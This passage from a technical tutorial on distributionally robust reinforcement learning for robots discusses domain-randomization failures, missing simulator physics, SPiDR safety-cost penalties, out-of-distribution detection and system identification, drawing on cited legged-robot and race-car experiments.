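Rollouts from p0 alone can't give a similar bound for a Wasserstein ball, because the adversary can move probability to values that p0 never produces. If every value where the policy succeeds is at least a distance δ from the nearest failure, a ball of radius ρ can raise the failure rate by at most ρ/δ. Policy A slides at friction 0.2 and succeeds at 0.5, so δ is 0.3 if only the three listed values are allowed, and a radius of 0.03 adds at most 10 percentage points. The sweeps are needed to find δ, which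 would be smaller if A also slid at 0.49.

### Common faults and their remedies

A timid policy earns a low return at the nominal parameters and gains little in the worst case. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example with a 19-kilogram, two-legged robot. They trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, with either a 15-kilogram payload or ground friction of 0.25. The narrow training range went up to a 3-kilogram payload and down to a friction of 0.4, so it excluded both test conditions, while the wide range included them. The table gives the share of ten-second driving commands that each policy completed, averaged over three training runs.

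| Training | Heavy payload | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization, with parameters inferred from history | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with identified mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model adapted to the test condition | 97% | 99% |

The widely randomized policy stayed stable by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. No adversary was involved, so a wide p0 can make a policy overly cautious even without a ball. Giving the policy a way to infer the parameters from its recent history removed most of the problem, although its success rate under the payload varied widely between training runs. The designer can also shrink the radius, narrow p0 or remove implausible parameter combinations. Before trying these, the designer should evaluate an ordinary domain-randomized policy on the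 same ball. If its worst-case average is higher than the robust policy's, the optimization failed, and the radius may be fine.

Sometimes the adversary stays in one corner of parameter space. This is fine if that corner is still the worst case, as the slick floor is for A, B and C, but it is a fault if the policy now does worse somewhere else and the adversary hasn't moved there. A sweep then finds lower returns outside the corner, as it would for the powertrain if training kept using the extreme that was worst for the classical controller. Restarting the adversary from several places usually exposes the problem. Training against several adversaries, or drawing a fixed share of episodes from p0, makes it less likely to recur.

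Unsolvable environments cause a different kind of stall. The worst distribution puts most of its weight on parameter values where the return stays at its lowest possible level, and the policy stops improving at every value. Training a specialist policy on one of these values alone can show whether it is solvable. If a well-trained specialist fails too, the value probably doesn't belong in the allowed set. Success shows that the task is possible there, though perhaps not for a policy that must also handle every other value.

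Another remedy is to score each policy by its shortfall from the best return available at each parameter value. Among A, B and C, the best return is 60 on the slick floor and 100 on the others. The largest shortfall is 60 for A, 25 for B and 20 for C, so this rule selects C. A floor where every policy earns zero adds no shortfall, so it can't affect the choice. The resulting guarantee covers the shortfall instead of the return.

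A worst case can also look mild because the search was weak. The clearest signs are that the worst average return keeps falling as the search gets more compute, or that different starting points lead to different answers. Random draws easily miss small regions. For example, if a policy fails only when three parameters are all in the lowest tenth of their ranges, that corner fills a thousandth of the space, and 300 uniform draws miss it 74 percent of the time. Gradient search can get stuck where the return is flat, as it did for the smoothed version of policy A. A tester can check the search by planting a failure, such as a small region where the return is set to zero, and seeing whether the search finds it.

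### When no parameter setting fits

The hardest fault to repair is a gap between simulation and reality that comes from missing physics. Aljalbout and colleagues list symptoms that help to trace the cause:

| What happens on the real robot | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Too little torque during rapid movements | Battery voltage drops under load |
| Objects slip out of the gripper | Simplified contact model |
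| Performance drifts and vibrations appear | Wear or changing temperature |
| Errors build up over long tasks | Numerical integration |
| Movements overshoot or fall short | Wrong parameter values |

Only the last cause can always be fixed by choosing a different ξ. For example, one robot that Bjelonic and colleagues tested reached about 4 metres per second when running in simulation but only about 3 in reality, because the battery limited the current. More joint damping might lower the simulated top speed, but it would also slow the legs during gentle walking, when the battery isn't a limit.

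One test for missing physics is to fit the parameters to recordings of slow movements and then predict recordings of fast ones. If the best values for the slow and fast recordings differ clearly, the simulator probably lacks something. Another warning sign is a fitted value that is inconsistent with a direct estimate. For one hip joint, Bjelonic and colleagues expected an inertia of about 0.025 kg m² from the motor and its firmware, but the fit to the whole robot gave 0.106. They attribute most of the difference to an underestimated leg inertia and effects of the firmware.

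Widening p0 may not help. In one *SPiDR* experiment, a policy for a simulated race car was trained with a simplified model and then tested in a simulator that included tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still left the domain-randomized policy over its safety limit. Better options are to add the missing effect to the simulator, apply random forces in its place, or learn a model from real data.

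Tests inside a learned model can also be misleading. Dai and colleagues trained a model on data from a single policy, and it predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the full simulator. They then varied the number of policies supplying the data while keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. The fine-tuned policy's normalized return rose from 0.15 with one policy to 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. A test inside a learned model is therefore informative only if the model's training data cover the kinds of movement that the tested policy makes.

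### Safety costs and SPiDR

Many robots must keep a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. Domain randomization usually applies the budget to the average cost over p0. Suppose half the simulated robots collide 2 times and the other half 18 times. The average of 10 meets a budget of 10, but a real robot that behaves like the second half would exceed it by 8.

*SPiDR* shows that the real cost can be higher still, because the real machine may differ from every simulator. Under its assumptions,

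real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average distance between simulated and real next states.

L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to another, and the distance is the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 99L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one. In a simple example from the paper, an action leads to a costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator but 0.6 in reality. A policy that just meets its budget in simulation exceeds it by 9 percent in reality. Reweighting the simulators would not reveal this excess, because they all use the same probability.

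The distance to reality is unknown, so the method uses disagreement between simulators instead. At every training step, the program also computes the next state under several other draws of ξ. It sums the variances of the state's components, multiplies the total by a constant λ and adds the result to the safety cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends strongly on the parameters. The reward is still averaged over p0, so the method is pessimistic only about safety. In three simulated tasks, eight extra draws were enough to keep the policy within the budget and added little training time.

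The hardware tests ran each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a four-legged robot. The legged robot incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to its limit. On both machines, policies trained by ordinary domain randomization met the cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while the SPiDR policies stayed within it. The legged robot performed its task about as well with either method. The car did better with SPiDR because the domain-randomized policy was faster and often overshot the target.

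A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget, but on the real car even a training budget of zero wasn't enough, partly because the optimizer didn't find a policy that met it. A smaller budget also penalizes all situations equally, whereas a penalty based on disagreement is concentrated on those the simulator predicts poorly.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the hardware results might suggest. It requires a penalty at least as large as the true error. Linking that error to the variance takes further assumptions, including that each simulator has a small KL divergence from the average of the simulators, which deterministic simulators with continuous parameters violate. If all the simulators omit the same effect, they may agree closely and still be wrong. The recommended procedure starts with λ large enough to make the penalty about as large as the safety cost, then lowers λ in real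 trials until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first trial is therefore safe only if the initial λ was large enough.

The test procedure computes the worst distribution twice, once for return and once for safety cost, because different parameters may be hardest for each. For example, a slow policy on a slick floor might lose most of its return without hitting anything.

### Detecting a system outside the training range

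A robot may also meet conditions that neither training nor testing covered. Ideally, a detector would flag this before the policy runs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses several critics, the networks that estimate returns. Training makes the critics accurate on data from familiar simulators and pushes their estimates apart on data from a wider range of simulators. The robot then runs a safe default policy to collect real data. If the critics disagree too much on those data, the designer widens the training range, retrains and checks again.

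Danesh and colleagues applied this to a real four-legged robot, using ten recorded runs of its default policy. When training varied the extra body mass within 1 kilogram of nominal, the critics' disagreement exceeded the threshold, so the team did not deploy the policy. After they widened the range to 3 kilograms and retrained, the disagreement fell below the updated threshold. The new policy completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated stone, including trials with a 3-kilogram payload.

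A decision to keep a policy off hardware is hard to verify, because checking it means running the rejected policy. Danesh and colleagues ran even the rejected policies in simulation, and returns rose as disagreement fell. Their method varies only one parameter at a time, and it needs real data that represent the conditions of use. Low disagreement also shows only that the data resemble the training data, and a policy can still behave badly on such data. Dai and colleagues' wide training range included both of their test conditions, so even a perfect detector of out-of-range conditions would have accepted the policy that walked on its knees.

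*Learning When to Stop* (2026) presents an imitation learning algorithm that checks the policy while it runs. The learner has an expert's actions in the training environment, but only recordings of the states the expert visited in the new one. Many policies may fit the training demonstrations equally well. The algorithm runs one of them, compares it with a few others, called validators, and stops as soon as a validator would act differently.

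A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument. If the expert and 19 validators are random draws from the same pool of policies, the chance that the expert is strictly the first of the 20 to disagree with the running policy is at most 1 in 20. With a suitable choice of pool, the proof also covers an expert who isn't a random draw. The resulting policy rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one its cost before stopping is close to the expert's, however much the dynamics have changed. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the length of the task if the total cost stays bounded.

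The theory doesn't yet cover policies trained by trial and error, which have no expert to record in the new environment. Stopping must also be safe, as it is when a car pulls over but not when a walking robot freezes in mid-stride.

### Would careful identification do as well?

Bjelonic and colleagues' results support a serious objection to distributionally robust training, which is that it may be unnecessary if the simulator is fitted closely enough to the robot. The team hangs a robot in the air, moves its legs for about 20 seconds and records the joint angles. CMA-ES then fits the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for 12 joints. They train the policy on the fitted simulator without randomizing any of these parameters. The method worked on three four-legged robots, and they report using it on more than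 ten others.

Fitting the simulator's parameters precisely may also save energy. One robot used 32 percent less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier version had with an older policy. Bjelonic and colleagues credit the precise fit, which made randomization unnecessary and let the robot walk with straighter knees. However, the two tests also differed in robot version and air temperature. They didn't train a policy with randomized joint parameters for comparison, so the experiment shows that identification can be enough, but not that robust training would have done worse.

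The same training still randomized ground friction, terrain and pushes. A joint's inertia stays nearly constant and is easy to measure with the robot in the air, but the friction of the next floor is unknown until the robot reaches it. Bjelonic and colleagues also say that the method fails if its assumptions are wrong, for example if the simulator has the wrong leg geometry, and that temperature and ageing shift the fitted values.

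In Dai and colleagues' comparison, identification worked very well for the payload, but on the slippery ground it estimated a friction of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy failed every time. Their own method was the most successful in both conditions. It also trained for one specific condition, using about 30 minutes of data from that condition. On the real robot, the adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and in all five on oiled ground, where the original policy had failed every trial. These results favour learning about the actual conditions over preparing for every possible one, provided that someone can collect the data and the conditions then stay the same.

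Lee recommends identifying the important parameters first and then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty, with realistic links between parameters. The same order suits distributionally robust training. Identification gives a good p0, and the ball covers errors in the fit and conditions that will change. If one robot has stable joints that an engineer can measure well, a ball over the joint parameters may only make the policy more cautious. There is a stronger case for a ball over floor friction, payloads and differences across a fleet. Neither Bjelonic and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues trained a distributionally robust policy, so their experiments don't show how much a ball would add after identification.
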